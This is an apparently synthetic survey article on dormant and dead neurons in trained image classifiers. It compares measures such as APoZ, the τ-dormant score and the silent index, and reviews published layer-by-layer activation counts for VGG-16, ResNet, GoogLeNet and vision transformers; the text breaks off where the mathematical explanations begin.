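# Dormant neurons in trained image classifiers and where they sit across layers

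## Definitions and measures of dormant neurons

Dormant neurons are units of a neural network that output zero, or nearly zero, on most or all inputs. They occur in networks that play games or process text as well as in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Engineers look for them because a neuron that never outputs anything is an obvious candidate for deletion. People who study how networks work look for them because the pattern of silence may carry information. The number of dormant neurons depends heavily on the definition. In a trained layer, almost every neuron can be silent for some class even though almost none are silent on every image.

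### Layers, channels and logits

A classifier is a stack of layers. The first layer takes in an image's pixel values, each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for each class. Layers near the image are called early, and layers near the class scores are called late. A hidden layer is any layer before the last.

Each layer consists of neurons, also called units. A neuron multiplies its inputs $x$ by a set of weights $w$, adds the products to a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$, the nonlinearity:

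$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad a = \sigma(z).$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation on that image. In many classifiers, $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to exactly zero.

During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network, computes how fast the error changes as each weight changes (the gradient), and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative $z$, so an image on which a neuron is silent supplies no gradient to that neuron's incoming weights. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maxwell's Demon at Work* that this makes a neuron that has gone silent on all images hard to revive. Their method promotes neuron death and removes the dead neurons to make the network smaller.

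In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input and produces a single number. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and produces one number at each position. The resulting map is called a channel, and a layer has as many channels as filters. Most researchers count one channel, taken over all positions, as one neuron. VGG-16, a much-studied classifier, has 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 fully connected ones. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 are also convolutional, but they add a block's input to its output through a residual connection, which lets the signal bypass the block.

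Vision transformers do not use convolutional layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a classifier that cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In each block, one component exchanges information between patches, and a small fully connected network, the MLP, processes each patch separately. Neuron counts for vision transformers usually refer to the hidden units of these MLPs.

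The scores that come out of the last layer are the logits. If the last hidden layer has activations $a_1, \dots, a_H$, the logit for class $c$ is

$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_{i=1}^{H} w_{c,i}\, a_i,$$

and the network turns logits into probabilities by taking $e^{\ell_c}$ for each class and dividing by the total. Only differences between logits matter in that step. A neuron that added 2 to every logit would change no probability at all.

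### Recording activations on a probe set

To measure dormancy, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs a set of images (the probe set) through it and records each neuron's output. A channel outputs a map of numbers for each image. Some researchers keep the value at every position. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, reduce the map to a single number, such as its mean or maximum. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues sum the map after the ReLU and check whether the total is zero. Because ReLU outputs cannot be negative, the total is zero only when every position is zero.

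The choice of images matters more. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues define silence over the entire training set, but in practice they check 512 training images, or 2,048 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Suppose a neuron is active on one image in 1,000. The chance that it is inactive on all 512 randomly drawn images, and so labeled dead, is $0.999^{512}$, or about 60%. With 50,000 images the chance is negligible. The smaller sample was still good enough for their pruning method, presumably because few neurons in their networks were active so rarely.

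Whether a neuron counts as dormant depends on what is in the probe set as well as its size. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) trained one network to steer three simulated drones and checked each neuron against each drone's observations separately. In the layers that choose actions, between 5% and 18% of the neurons were dormant on one drone's observations but not on another's. The same can happen in a classifier, where a neuron that responds to dogs will look dormant on a probe set of vehicles.

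### Dead neurons

The strictest measure is a yes-or-no test. Neuron $i$ is dead on a probe set $D$ if

$$a_i(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every image } x \in D,$$

and for a channel the condition has to hold at every position too. Adding images to $D$ can only lower the number of dead neurons, never raise it, so a count from a finite probe set is an upper bound on the number that are silent on everything.

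*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, a mathematical paper from 2020, calls a neuron dead only if it is silent over the network's whole input domain. Experiments on a finite set of images cannot establish this directly. The survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls a ReLU neuron inactive when it currently transmits nothing. It notes that such neurons can become active again as training continues, and reserves "dead" for those that are inactive for all or almost all of training. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues likewise require that a neuron become inactive and stay inactive. Once training is over, the distinction between inactive and dead disappears, leaving only the test of whether a neuron is silent on a probe set.

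### How often a neuron is silent

A yes-or-no test treats a neuron that responds to one image in 50,000 exactly like one that responds to all of them. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, wanted a graded measure for deciding which neurons to delete, and defined the average percentage of zeros, or APoZ. For channel $c$,

$$\mathrm{APoZ}_c = \frac{1}{N M} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\,O_{c,j}(k) = 0\,\big],$$

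where $N$ is the number of images, $M$ the number of positions in the map, $O_{c,j}(k)$ the output of the channel at position $j$ on image $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a fully connected neuron $M = 1$. Hu and colleagues computed it over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. An APoZ of 100% is the same thing as being dead on the probe set. An APoZ near 50% is unremarkable, since a neuron whose weighted sum is as often negative as positive will output zero half the time.

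The firing rate is the share of images and positions at which the neuron outputs more than zero. For ReLU, it equals one minus APoZ. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, call it the activation probability, $\Pr[y > 0]$, and measure it in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes.

In a convolutional layer, APoZ averages over positions as well as images, so a channel that responds on every image can have the same APoZ as one that rarely responds. Take a channel with a map of 14 by 14, or 196, positions. If it responds at exactly one position on every image, its APoZ is 195/196, or 99.5%. A second channel that responds at every position on one image in 200 and nowhere on the rest also has an APoZ of 99.5%. A high APoZ may therefore mean that the channel detects something small, and per-image activations are needed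 to distinguish the two cases.

### Silence for whole classes

A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on a single image is behaving normally. One that outputs zero on most images has a high average percentage of zeros (APoZ), and one that outputs zero on all of them is dead. Neither measure identifies a neuron that is silent on every image of some classes but active on images of others. To find such neurons, one must split the probe set by class and apply the dead-neuron test to each part.

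*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) counts silent neurons separately for each class in plain fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each. It calls a neuron "dead in class $c$" if it is silent on all training images of that class, and class-selective if this holds for only some classes. Counts for single classes can differ greatly from counts over the whole training set. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, an average of 2,278 neurons in the last hidden layer, or 56%, were silent for a given class at the end of training. Yet 4,095 of the 4,096 were silent for some classes and active for others, so only about one neuron could have been silent for all classes. The paper introduces these neurons as ones that "never activate for any sample", and a reader who took that phrase literally would mistake the 56% for the fraction of the layer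 that is dead on the whole training set.

Per-class counts also use smaller samples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a neuron that fires at random on one image in 1,000 would appear dead in a given class about 60% of the time, even though it is not class-selective.

### Networks without exact zeros

Everything so far relies on ReLU returning a true zero, and the standard vision transformer does not use ReLU. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, its MLPs use the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, a smoother relative:

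$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below $z$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, who proposed it, contrast it with ReLU by noting that it weights inputs by their magnitude where ReLU gates them by sign. Strongly negative sums shrink towards zero, *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) notes, but they do not reach it. At $z = -1$ the output is about −0.16, at $z = -3$ about −0.004, and at $z = -5$ about −0.0000014. Apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, the output is zero only when $z$ is exactly zero. An APoZ computed on such a network would come out close to 0% for every neuron, however quiet. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number such as 0.01 instead of discarding them, creates the same difficulty.

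One solution is to change the network. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, a 2022 study of how few neurons are active at once in transformers, replaced GELU with ReLU to count non-zero entries. Accuracy on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, fell only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58%, but the counts describe the altered network, not the one people ordinarily use.

The other way is to replace "equal to zero" with "close to zero". Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call a neuron $\epsilon$-inactive if $|a| < \epsilon$ on the images they check, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ in their monitoring of training. Oikarinen and Weng count a neuron as dead if its maximum activation over the probe set is below 0.01. The two rules can differ when activations are negative. GELU, for example, has a minimum of about −0.17, at $z$ near −0.75. A neuron that stayed near this minimum on every image would be dead under Oikarinen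 and Weng's rule but not $\epsilon$-inactive, because its absolute output would be about seventeen times the threshold. It would still pass a nonzero value to the next layer, but if that value never changed, the next layer could absorb it into its bias, so calling the neuron dead has some justification.

### The τ-dormant score

A fixed threshold such as 0.01 has an obvious weakness: typical activations may be around 10 in one layer and 0.1 in another. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare each neuron with its own layer instead. Their subject was reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, though they also ran a check on a CIFAR-10 classifier. For neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons the score is

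$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|a_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|a_k(x)|},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}$ means the average over the probe set. The numerator is the neuron's mean absolute activation and the denominator is the average of that quantity over the layer. The neuron is $\tau$-dormant if $s_i \le \tau$. At $\tau = 0$ a ReLU neuron is dormant exactly when it is dead. Sokar and colleagues used 0 for most of their analysis, and 0.025 or 0.1 when they went on to reset dormant neurons during training.

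They write that they normalise the scores so that these "sum to 1 within a layer", but under their formula the scores sum to the number of neurons, $H$, and average 1, because each neuron's numerator is divided by the average numerator in the layer. The slip changes the meaning of the thresholds. Under the formula, $\tau = 0.1$ selects neurons below a tenth of the layer's average. If the scores really summed to 1, an average neuron in a layer of 512 would score about 0.002, and nearly the whole layer would count as dormant at a threshold of 0.1. Later papers by other groups, including *PRIME*, define the score as a ratio to the layer average, which agrees with the formula.

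Because the score is relative to the layer average, it can mark ordinary neurons as dormant and miss layers in which every neuron is nearly inactive. Suppose 99 neurons in a layer of 100 have a mean activation of 1 and the other has a mean of 1,000. The layer average is 10.99, so the 99 neurons score 0.09 each and all count as dormant at $\tau = 0.1$, solely because of the one large activation. Conversely, since scores always average 1, no threshold below 1 can mark an entire layer as dormant. Oikarinen and Weng found such a layer in a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, where every MLP neuron in the last block stayed under their absolute threshold of 0.01. The relative scores of those neurons would still have averaged 1, or been undefined if all the activations had been exactly zero.

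Thresholds also differ a good deal between papers. *PRIME* sets $\tau$ at 0.5, so a neuron at half its layer's average counts as dormant. A percentage of dormant neurons means little without the $\tau$ used to compute it.

### Activation and contribution

Hu and colleagues reasoned that a neuron whose outputs are mostly zero contributes very little to later layers and to the final result. Sokar and colleagues expected low-activation neurons to have less impact than high-activation ones. Both expectations are plausible, but neither follows from the definitions, because the definitions don't include an activation's effect on later layers.

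If the four neurons in a last hidden layer have mean activations of 2, 1, 0.96 and 0.04, the layer average is 1, so each neuron's score equals its mean activation. The fourth neuron is dormant at $\tau = 0.1$ but not at $\tau = 0.025$. If the scores were instead normalized to sum to 1, it would score 0.01 and be dormant at both thresholds. Suppose the first neuron's weight to one logit is 0.1 and the fourth's is 50. On an image where the activations take their mean values, the first neuron adds $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ to the logit, while the fourth adds $0.04 \times 50 = 2$, which is ten times as much from a fiftieth of the activation.

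| Neuron | Mean activation | Score $s_i$ | Dormant at τ = 0.1 | Dormant at τ = 0.025 | Weight to the logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | no | no | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | no | no | not specified | not specified |
| Third | 0.96 | 0.96 | no | no | not specified | not specified |
| Fourth | 0.04 | 0.04 | yes | no | 50 | 2 |

A weight ratio of 500 to 1 is extreme, and finding out whether trained classifiers contain anything like it requires measurement. But a neuron with a low mean activation can also affect the classification without unusual weights. A neuron with a mean of 0.04 might output 4 on one image in a hundred and zero on the rest. With an ordinary outgoing weight of 1, it adds 4 to the logit on those images, which may well decide the class.

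A neuron's contribution is the part of an output score that can be attributed to it on one input. It depends on the neuron's activation and its effect downstream. In the last hidden layer, the contribution is the activation times the neuron's weight to that output. In earlier layers, the effect passes through more nonlinearities, so researchers need an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients to estimate it. A summary such as the Hoyer index then measures how unevenly contributions are spread across a layer. Activation alone determines the direct contribution only for a dead ReLU neuron, which outputs zero on every image in the probe set and therefore contributes zero whatever its outgoing weights.

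Some measures try to capture part of the downstream effect with little computation. Researchers on continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, have used a utility score that combines a neuron's activation with the size of its outgoing weights. In the example, this score would rank the fourth neuron above the first. Sokar and colleagues got similar results when they used such a score in place of their own to choose which neurons to reset in game-playing networks. This is some evidence that the two scores often select much the same neurons, at least for that purpose.

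### Adding the gradient: the silent index

He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take a different route. They were training a network to choose video quality over a changing internet connection, and wanted to reset neurons that had stopped being useful without disturbing any that were still learning. Low activation alone struck them as insufficient grounds, so they added a second term:

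$$\xi_i = s_i + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|g_i(x)|, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_{i,j}}\right|.$$

Here $s_i$ is the dormancy score, $w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,k}$ are the neuron's incoming weights, and $F$ is the sum of the network's outputs over a batch of inputs. The gradient term $g_i$ measures how much a small change in those weights would change the outputs. In practice, He and Liu call a neuron silent only if $s_i \le 0.5$ and $g_i \le 0.05$.

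By the chain rule, the derivative of $F$ with respect to $w_{i,j}$ for a single input is the product of the effect of the neuron's activation on the output, the slope of the nonlinearity at $z_i$, and the input $x_j$. The fourth neuron in the example would not be labeled dormant, because its activation is positive, so its slope is 1, and its downstream effect is 50. If a ReLU neuron has a negative sum on every image, its slope is always zero, so the gradient term is zero whatever the outgoing weights are. The index therefore agrees with the dead-neuron test on dead ReLU neurons, and the gradient term makes a difference for neurons that have low activation but are not dead.

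A neuron's score can depend on which gradient is used. Qiu and colleagues restate the definition using the derivative with respect to the neuron's activation instead of its incoming weights, and they divide both terms by the layer's average activation. That derivative leaves out the slope of the activation function, so a dead ReLU neuron with large outgoing weights scores zero on He and Liu's gradient term and high on the restated one. For their own method, Qiu and colleagues use another quantity, the gradient of the training error with respect to the incoming weights. In one layer of their drone controller, about 45% of the neurons had low activation and only about 17% had a low gradient, so at least 28% of the layer had low activation but still received a training signal.

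A test based on the gradient of the error suits a network in the middle of training. In a finished classifier that fits its training images almost perfectly, the error is near zero and so is its gradient for every neuron, so the test would classify every neuron as inactive. He and Liu's gradient of the outputs avoids this problem, which makes it the better candidate for image classifiers, though their evidence comes from video streaming.

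### Which question each measure answers

Only the last three rows of the table involve the network's output. Ablation, in the final row, means fixing a neuron's activation, usually at zero or at its mean, and observing the result.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Dead neuron | Does the neuron output anything at all on these images? |
| Class-selective dead neuron | Are there whole classes on which it is silent, and others on which it is not? |
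| APoZ and firing rate | At what share of images and positions does it output zero, or more than zero? |
| Absolute threshold (such as 0.01) | Does its output ever rise noticeably above zero, or leave a narrow band around it? |
| τ-dormant score | How large is its average output beside that of its layer? |
| Silent index | Is it quiet, and would small changes to its incoming weights also leave the output where it is? |
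| Contribution | How much of this score, on this image, comes from this neuron? |
| Ablation | What does the classifier do differently when the neuron's activation no longer varies? |

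## Activation counts in published image classifiers

In 2016, Hu and colleagues introduced APoZ and published its average for every hidden layer of VGG-16, a network from 2014. Figures for every layer are still uncommon. The table gives their averages over ImageNet's validation images. CONV3-2 is the second convolutional layer of the third block, and FC6 and FC7 are fully connected. The last column gives the number of positions at which an average neuron fires on an average image, calculated by multiplying the share of non-zero outputs by the number of positions in the layer's map.

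| Layer | Neurons | Positions per neuron | Mean APoZ | Active positions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1-1 | 64 | 50,176 | 47.07% | 26,600 |
| CONV1-2 | 64 | 50,176 | 31.34% | 34,500 |
| CONV2-1 | 128 | 12,544 | 33.91% | 8,290 |
| CONV2-2 | 128 | 12,544 | 51.98% | 6,020 |
| CONV3-1 | 256 | 3,136 | 47.93% | 1,630 |
| CONV3-2 | 256 | 3,136 | 48.84% | 1,600 |
| CONV3-3 | 256 | 3,136 | 69.93% | 943 |
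| CONV4-1 | 512 | 784 | 65.33% | 272 |
| CONV4-2 | 512 | 784 | 70.76% | 229 |
| CONV4-3 | 512 | 784 | 87.30% | 100 |
| CONV5-1 | 512 | 196 | 76.51% | 46 |
| CONV5-2 | 512 | 196 | 79.73% | 40 |
| CONV5-3 | 512 | 196 | 93.19% | 13 |
| FC6 | 4,096 | 1 | 75.26% | 0.25 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 1 | 74.14% | 0.26 |

The averages start at 47% in the first layer, drop to 31% in the second, and then climb, with some reversals, to 93% in CONV5-3. They fall to about 75% in the fully connected layers.

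From the second block on, the share of zeros jumps at each block's last layer and drops at the start of the next block. VGG-16 applies max pooling after each block, replacing every two-by-two square of positions with its largest value. A pooled value is zero only if all four originals are zero, so the next layer receives a smaller share of zeros than the APoZ measured before pooling. If the zeros in CONV5-3 were independent, $0.9319^4$, or 75%, of the pooled values would be zero. Active positions tend to sit side by side, so the real share is probably between 75% and 93%. Pooling may also cause the jumps, since a layer just before it loses less by leaving positions at zero, but this is conjecture.

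Only 631 of the 12,416 neurons in these layers, or 5%, have an APoZ above 90%. No more than 631 can be dead on the validation images, because a dead neuron has an APoZ of 100%. At least 164 of the 631 must be in CONV5-3, because that layer's 512 neurons have an average APoZ of 93.19%. This minimum assumes that those 164 never fire and that all the others in the layer sit at exactly 90%, so the true number is almost certainly higher. That leaves at most 467 among the 8,192 fully connected neurons, or 6% of them. Hu and colleagues deleted many high-APoZ neurons and retrained without losing accuracy, but no one could have predicted that result from the count alone.

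### High APoZ without silence

A channel in CONV5-3 that fires at 10 of its 196 positions on every image has an APoZ of 94.9%, so it would be among the 631 even though it is never silent. The average channel in that layer fires at about 13 positions per image. As with the two 14-by-14 channels compared earlier, the average alone does not show whether the activations are spread across all images or concentrated in a few.

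A high APoZ means less in layers with larger feature maps. A first-layer channel that fired at only 10 positions on each image would respond to every image yet have an APoZ of 99.98%. Neurons in FC6 and FC7 have one output per image, so their APoZ is the share of images on which they are silent, which averages three in four. Neurons in these layers may well be silent on more images than channels in CONV5-3 are, although their APoZ is 18 points lower.

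A neuron that outputs zero on every image in a probe set can still respond to other images. In *The Impact of Rarely-firing Nodes in Neural Networks on Representational Geometry*, Truong, Bavaresco and Hasson identified neurons in the penultimate layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, that output zero on all 120 pictures in a set of fruit. They then ran ImageNet's test images through the network and kept only those neurons' outputs. The neurons did respond, and one of the strongest patterns in their combined activity picked out images with repeated vertical shapes, such as dogs and people. Some classifiers do contain many dead neurons. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier count by Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, in which up to 70% of the features in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 were silent on the whole training set, compared with at most 5% for Hu and colleagues' ImageNet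 version.

The clearest demonstration that layers with similar shares of zero activations can have very different shares of dead neurons comes from language models. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer language model and counted the MLP neurons active on a single token (a word or piece of a word) and over a batch of 8,192 tokens. On an average token, 4.1% of neurons were active in the first layer and 3.0% in the last. Over the whole batch, however, 87% of first-layer neurons were never active, compared with 4% in the last layer, a difference that the per-token counts did not reveal. Dead neurons are also concentrated near the input in a larger open-weight language model examined in *Aurora* (2026), where almost none occur after layer ten.

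### Averages over neurons and over positions

Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, report that on average 48% of VGG-16's neurons were inactive on an ImageNet picture. That seems inconsistent with the table above, in which most layers are well over 60%. Averaging Hu and colleagues' figures over all 12,416 neurons gives 73.5%.

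The difference arises because Szymanski and colleagues, according to a footnote, count every position in a map as a separate neuron. The two layers of the first block have 1% of VGG-16's channels but 47% of its positions, while the fully connected layers have 66% of the neurons and less than 0.1% of the positions. Weighting Hu and colleagues' table by positions instead of neurons lowers the average from 73.5% to about 47%, within a point of Szymanski and colleagues' 48%, so the two papers agree about the network despite their different headline figures.

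In a small network with two convolutional layers, Szymanski and colleagues found 83% of neurons inactive on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 81% on CIFAR-10. A large share of neurons can therefore be inactive even when the network and dataset are small.

### GoogLeNet and LeNet

In *Distill-Net*, Motamedi, Fong and colleagues (2018) aimed to run large classifiers on small devices by skipping neurons that a given task did not need. Their case study was GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier built from modules that apply filters of several sizes in parallel. The share of outputs they classed as dormant rose from 0.57 in an early convolutional layer to 0.98 in the last module.

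This looks like a stronger form of VGG-16's trend, but it was measured differently and on much less data, with only one sample image and nine layers. Motamedi and colleagues counted small positive outputs as well as zeros. They searched for the largest cutoff below which outputs could be set to zero without changing the classification. The 0.98 therefore depends on both the number of exact zeros and how much error the network tolerates. If late layers tolerate a higher cutoff than early ones, the share would rise with depth even if the number of exact zeros stayed the same. An earlier paper, *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017), counted only exact zeros during the training of GoogLeNet and two older networks, and found that they made up roughly 50% to 95% of ReLU outputs.

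The 0.98 is the share of individual output values that were zero on the image, not the share of channels that were silent. GoogLeNet's last module outputs a 7 by 7 map for each of its 1,024 channels, or 50,176 values in total, so about 1,000 of them (2%) were nonzero. Those could all come from as few as 21 channels, or be spread across almost every channel in the layer.

For LeNet, a small digit classifier from the 1990s, the counts cover fully connected layers and are easier to interpret. Truong and colleagues trained 50 copies of LeNet-5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the penultimate layer's outputs on images held back from training. About 40% of the neurons output zero on more than 80% of the images. Hu and colleagues had earlier studied a version of LeNet trained on MNIST with 500 neurons in its penultimate layer, and only 54 of them (11%) output zero that often. The networks differ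 in layout and their training may also differ, so the gap has no single obvious cause, and neither figure can safely be quoted as typical.

The cutoff matters about as much. In Hu and colleagues' layer, 154 neurons (31%) had an APoZ above 60%, 87 were above 70%, 54 above 80% and 33 (7%) above 90%. These counts show no natural break between ordinary and quiet neurons.

### Residual networks

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* is mainly about transformers, but an appendix covers ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In every layer, more than 10% of the outputs were non-zero, and layers near the class scores had more zeros than layers near the image.

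In ResNet-50, the share of active outputs roughly follows a sawtooth pattern across the layers rather than a steady trend. The network has 16 blocks in four stages, with smaller feature maps in each successive stage, and every block contains three convolutions, each followed by a ReLU. After a block's first convolution, the share of active outputs falls over the course of a stage and jumps back up when the next stage begins. After the second, it falls quickly at the start of a stage and then levels off. After the third, it rises slowly during a stage and drops when the next begins.

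The residual connection probably explains that last pattern. The third ReLU acts on the sum of the block's own result and the block's input. The input is the output of an earlier ReLU, so it is never negative, and adding it makes a positive sum more likely. This effect builds up from block to block. At the start of a new stage, the input passes through an extra convolution to fit the smaller map. That convolution can produce negative numbers, so the build-up starts again. If so, a late layer in a residual network can be highly active simply because of where it sits relative to an addition.

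*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* plots its ResNet results as curves. Two other papers give numbers by stage, both for altered networks. *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (2021) reports that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with 20% of its weights removed, 28.9% of outputs were zero in the first stage and 49.2%, 62.4% and 65.5% in the next three. With 74% of the weights removed, the rise was a little smaller, from 35.7% to 64.5%. *Joint Regularization on Activations and Weights for Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports that in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the share of active outputs fell from 39.9% after the initial convolution to 19.4%, 19.6%, 12.7% and 7.9% in the four stages. The method pushes activations towards zero during training, so these shares are probably lower than in an ordinary ResNet-50, and it may have affected some stages more than others.

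### Vision transformers

Nearly all counts of zeros in vision transformers come from versions rebuilt with ReLU in place of GELU. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports counts for ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each. After training on ImageNet-21k, 6.3% of the network's MLP outputs were above zero, compared with 5.7% after training on ordinary ImageNet.

These percentages are averages over patches, so they have the same problem as APoZ in convolutional layers. ViT-B/16 cuts a standard 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches, so 6.3% means that a neuron fires on an average of about 12 patches per image, close to the 13 positions where an average CONV5-3 channel fires in VGG-16. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* includes a direct check for dead neurons, but on T5, a text model. Every neuron in T5's first MLP layer fired during a run of 409,600 tokens. The rarest fired on about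 0.001% of them, or roughly four tokens, and the other layers looked similar. That result may not hold for images, or even for other text models, given what Wild and Anderson found in theirs.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, trained ReLU transformers from scratch and measured the share of MLP outputs that were active on test images. On ImageNet, the share was 8.7% in ViT-B and 5.7% in Swin-B, a transformer that exchanges information within small windows of the image. In ViT-L, a larger model trained on Places365 scene photographs, it was 3.9%. The paper calls this share "sparsity", so lower sparsity means more zeros. Peng and colleagues suggest that Swin-B has more zeros than ViT-B because it has 24 blocks instead of 12. That may be right, but the two designs also differ in many other ways.

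*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the count of zeros depends on the activation function. In a trained MaxViT-Tiny, which mixes convolution with attention, 1.5% of activation outputs were zero with GELU, although about 70% of the sums going into the GELUs were negative. After the researchers replaced GELU with ReLU and trained for one more epoch (a single pass through the training images), 74.0% of the outputs were zero. Accuracy went from 70.30% to 70.15%. The share of negative sums hardly changed, so counting zeros under GELU had missed negative sums that were already there.

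| Network | Training data | Share of zeros | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 with ReLU | ImageNet-21k | 93.7% | *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* |
| ViT-B/16 with ReLU | ImageNet | 94.3% | *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* |
| ViT-B with ReLU | ImageNet | 91.3% | Peng and colleagues |
| Swin-B with ReLU | ImageNet | 94.3% | Peng and colleagues |
| ViT-L with ReLU | Places365 | 96.1% | Peng and colleagues |
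| MaxViT-Tiny with GELU | ImageNet | 1.5% | Shvetsov and colleagues |
| MaxViT-Tiny, switched to ReLU | ImageNet | 74.0% | Shvetsov and colleagues |

Transformers do not show VGG-16's steady rise. According to *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, the first few and last few layers are more active than the middle ones in every transformer it covers. Peng and colleagues report a different pattern in Swin-B, where the deeper half has the most zeros.

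### What the depth trend depends on

In VGG-16, deeper layers have smaller maps and more neurons, so depth, map size or width could explain the rise in zeros. Shrinking maps cannot fully explain it, because zeros also rise within a block, where map size and width are constant. They go from 65% to 71% to 87% in the fourth block, and from 77% to 80% to 93% in the fifth. Part of each rise is the jump in the last layer before pooling, but the trend remains when those layers are left out. The first layers of the five blocks average 47%, 34%, 48%, 65% and 77%. FC6 also has fewer zeros than CONV5-3, although it has one position per neuron and CONV5-3 has 196.

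Width has some effect of its own. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* compares ResNet-18 at its normal width with versions two and four times as wide, and the wider networks had a smaller active share in every layer except the last. Since depth was the same in all three, part of the apparent depth effect in VGG-16 may come from its wider late layers. Width can't explain all of it, because CONV4-1 and CONV5-1 both have 512 neurons but differ by 11 points. Hu and colleagues' results show the opposite pattern for narrower versions of LeNet trained from scratch, where the share of neurons with an APoZ above 90% rose from 7% of 500 to 10% of 420 and 11% of 303. These differences amount to only a few neurons, and the preceding layer was narrower too, so the ResNet comparison deserves more weight.

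The choice of threshold can create, exaggerate or erase a trend. GoogLeNet's rise to 0.98 depends partly on a cutoff tied to the classification. In the pruned ResNet-18, replacing ReLU with Swish, a smooth function, left fewer than 1% zeros in every stage, and the share fell from 0.33% in the first stage to 0.16% in the last instead of rising. This reversal is not evidence that the late layers had become the most active.

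Architecture makes the largest difference, and even two kinds of layer within one network can have quite different shares of active neurons. MLP-Mixer is an image classifier that alternates MLPs working across patches with MLPs working within a patch. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, the first four of its within-patch layers had almost the same share of zeros as those of a vision transformer, while the across-patch layers had more than half their outputs active at every depth. The paper's tentative explanation is that the across-patch layers are narrow, with 384 neurons.

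The papers disagree about why residual networks have fewer zeros than transformers. Shvetsov and colleagues credit batch normalisation, which recentres a neuron's sums around their average before the ReLU and so stops them from drifting below zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* raises the same possibility, but reports that removing batch normalisation from ResNet-18 changed the share of zeros very little outside a few layers. This test is more direct evidence, because Shvetsov and colleagues compared a residual network with other architectures. However, the test changed more than the normalisation. ResNet-18 trains poorly without it, so the experiment also needed a learning rate ten times lower and an extra scaling factor in each block.

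Few layer-by-layer counts exist for modern classifiers as used in practice. The ResNet-50 curves come without a table and show the share of zeros, not the number of channels that never fire. Shvetsov and colleagues ran pretrained copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but recorded the range of each layer's activations rather than counts. ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, seems to have no published count, and because it uses GELU, a count of exact zeros would not be very informative anyway. Oikarinen and Weng observed that every MLP neuron in the last block of ViT-L/16 stayed below 0.01, a rare layer-level figure for an unmodified vision transformer. In the ReLU versions, however, the last few layers are among the more active. These results may not conflict, since the models differ in size and training as well as activation function, but they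 are a reason not to assume that a ReLU network's profile matches the original's.

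## Mathematical explanations of why neurons fall silent

Counts of zeros show which layers are quiet but not how they became quiet. Some neurons are silent at random initialization and others fall silent during training, so a single explanation need not cover both. The explanations all start from the fact that a ReLU neuron stops learning if its pre-activation is negative on every image.

### Zero gradient and the ways back

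Training lowers an error $E$, averaged over $N$ images. The chain rule gives the gradient for the incoming weight $w_j$:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \delta(x)\,\sigma'(z(x))\,x_j.$$

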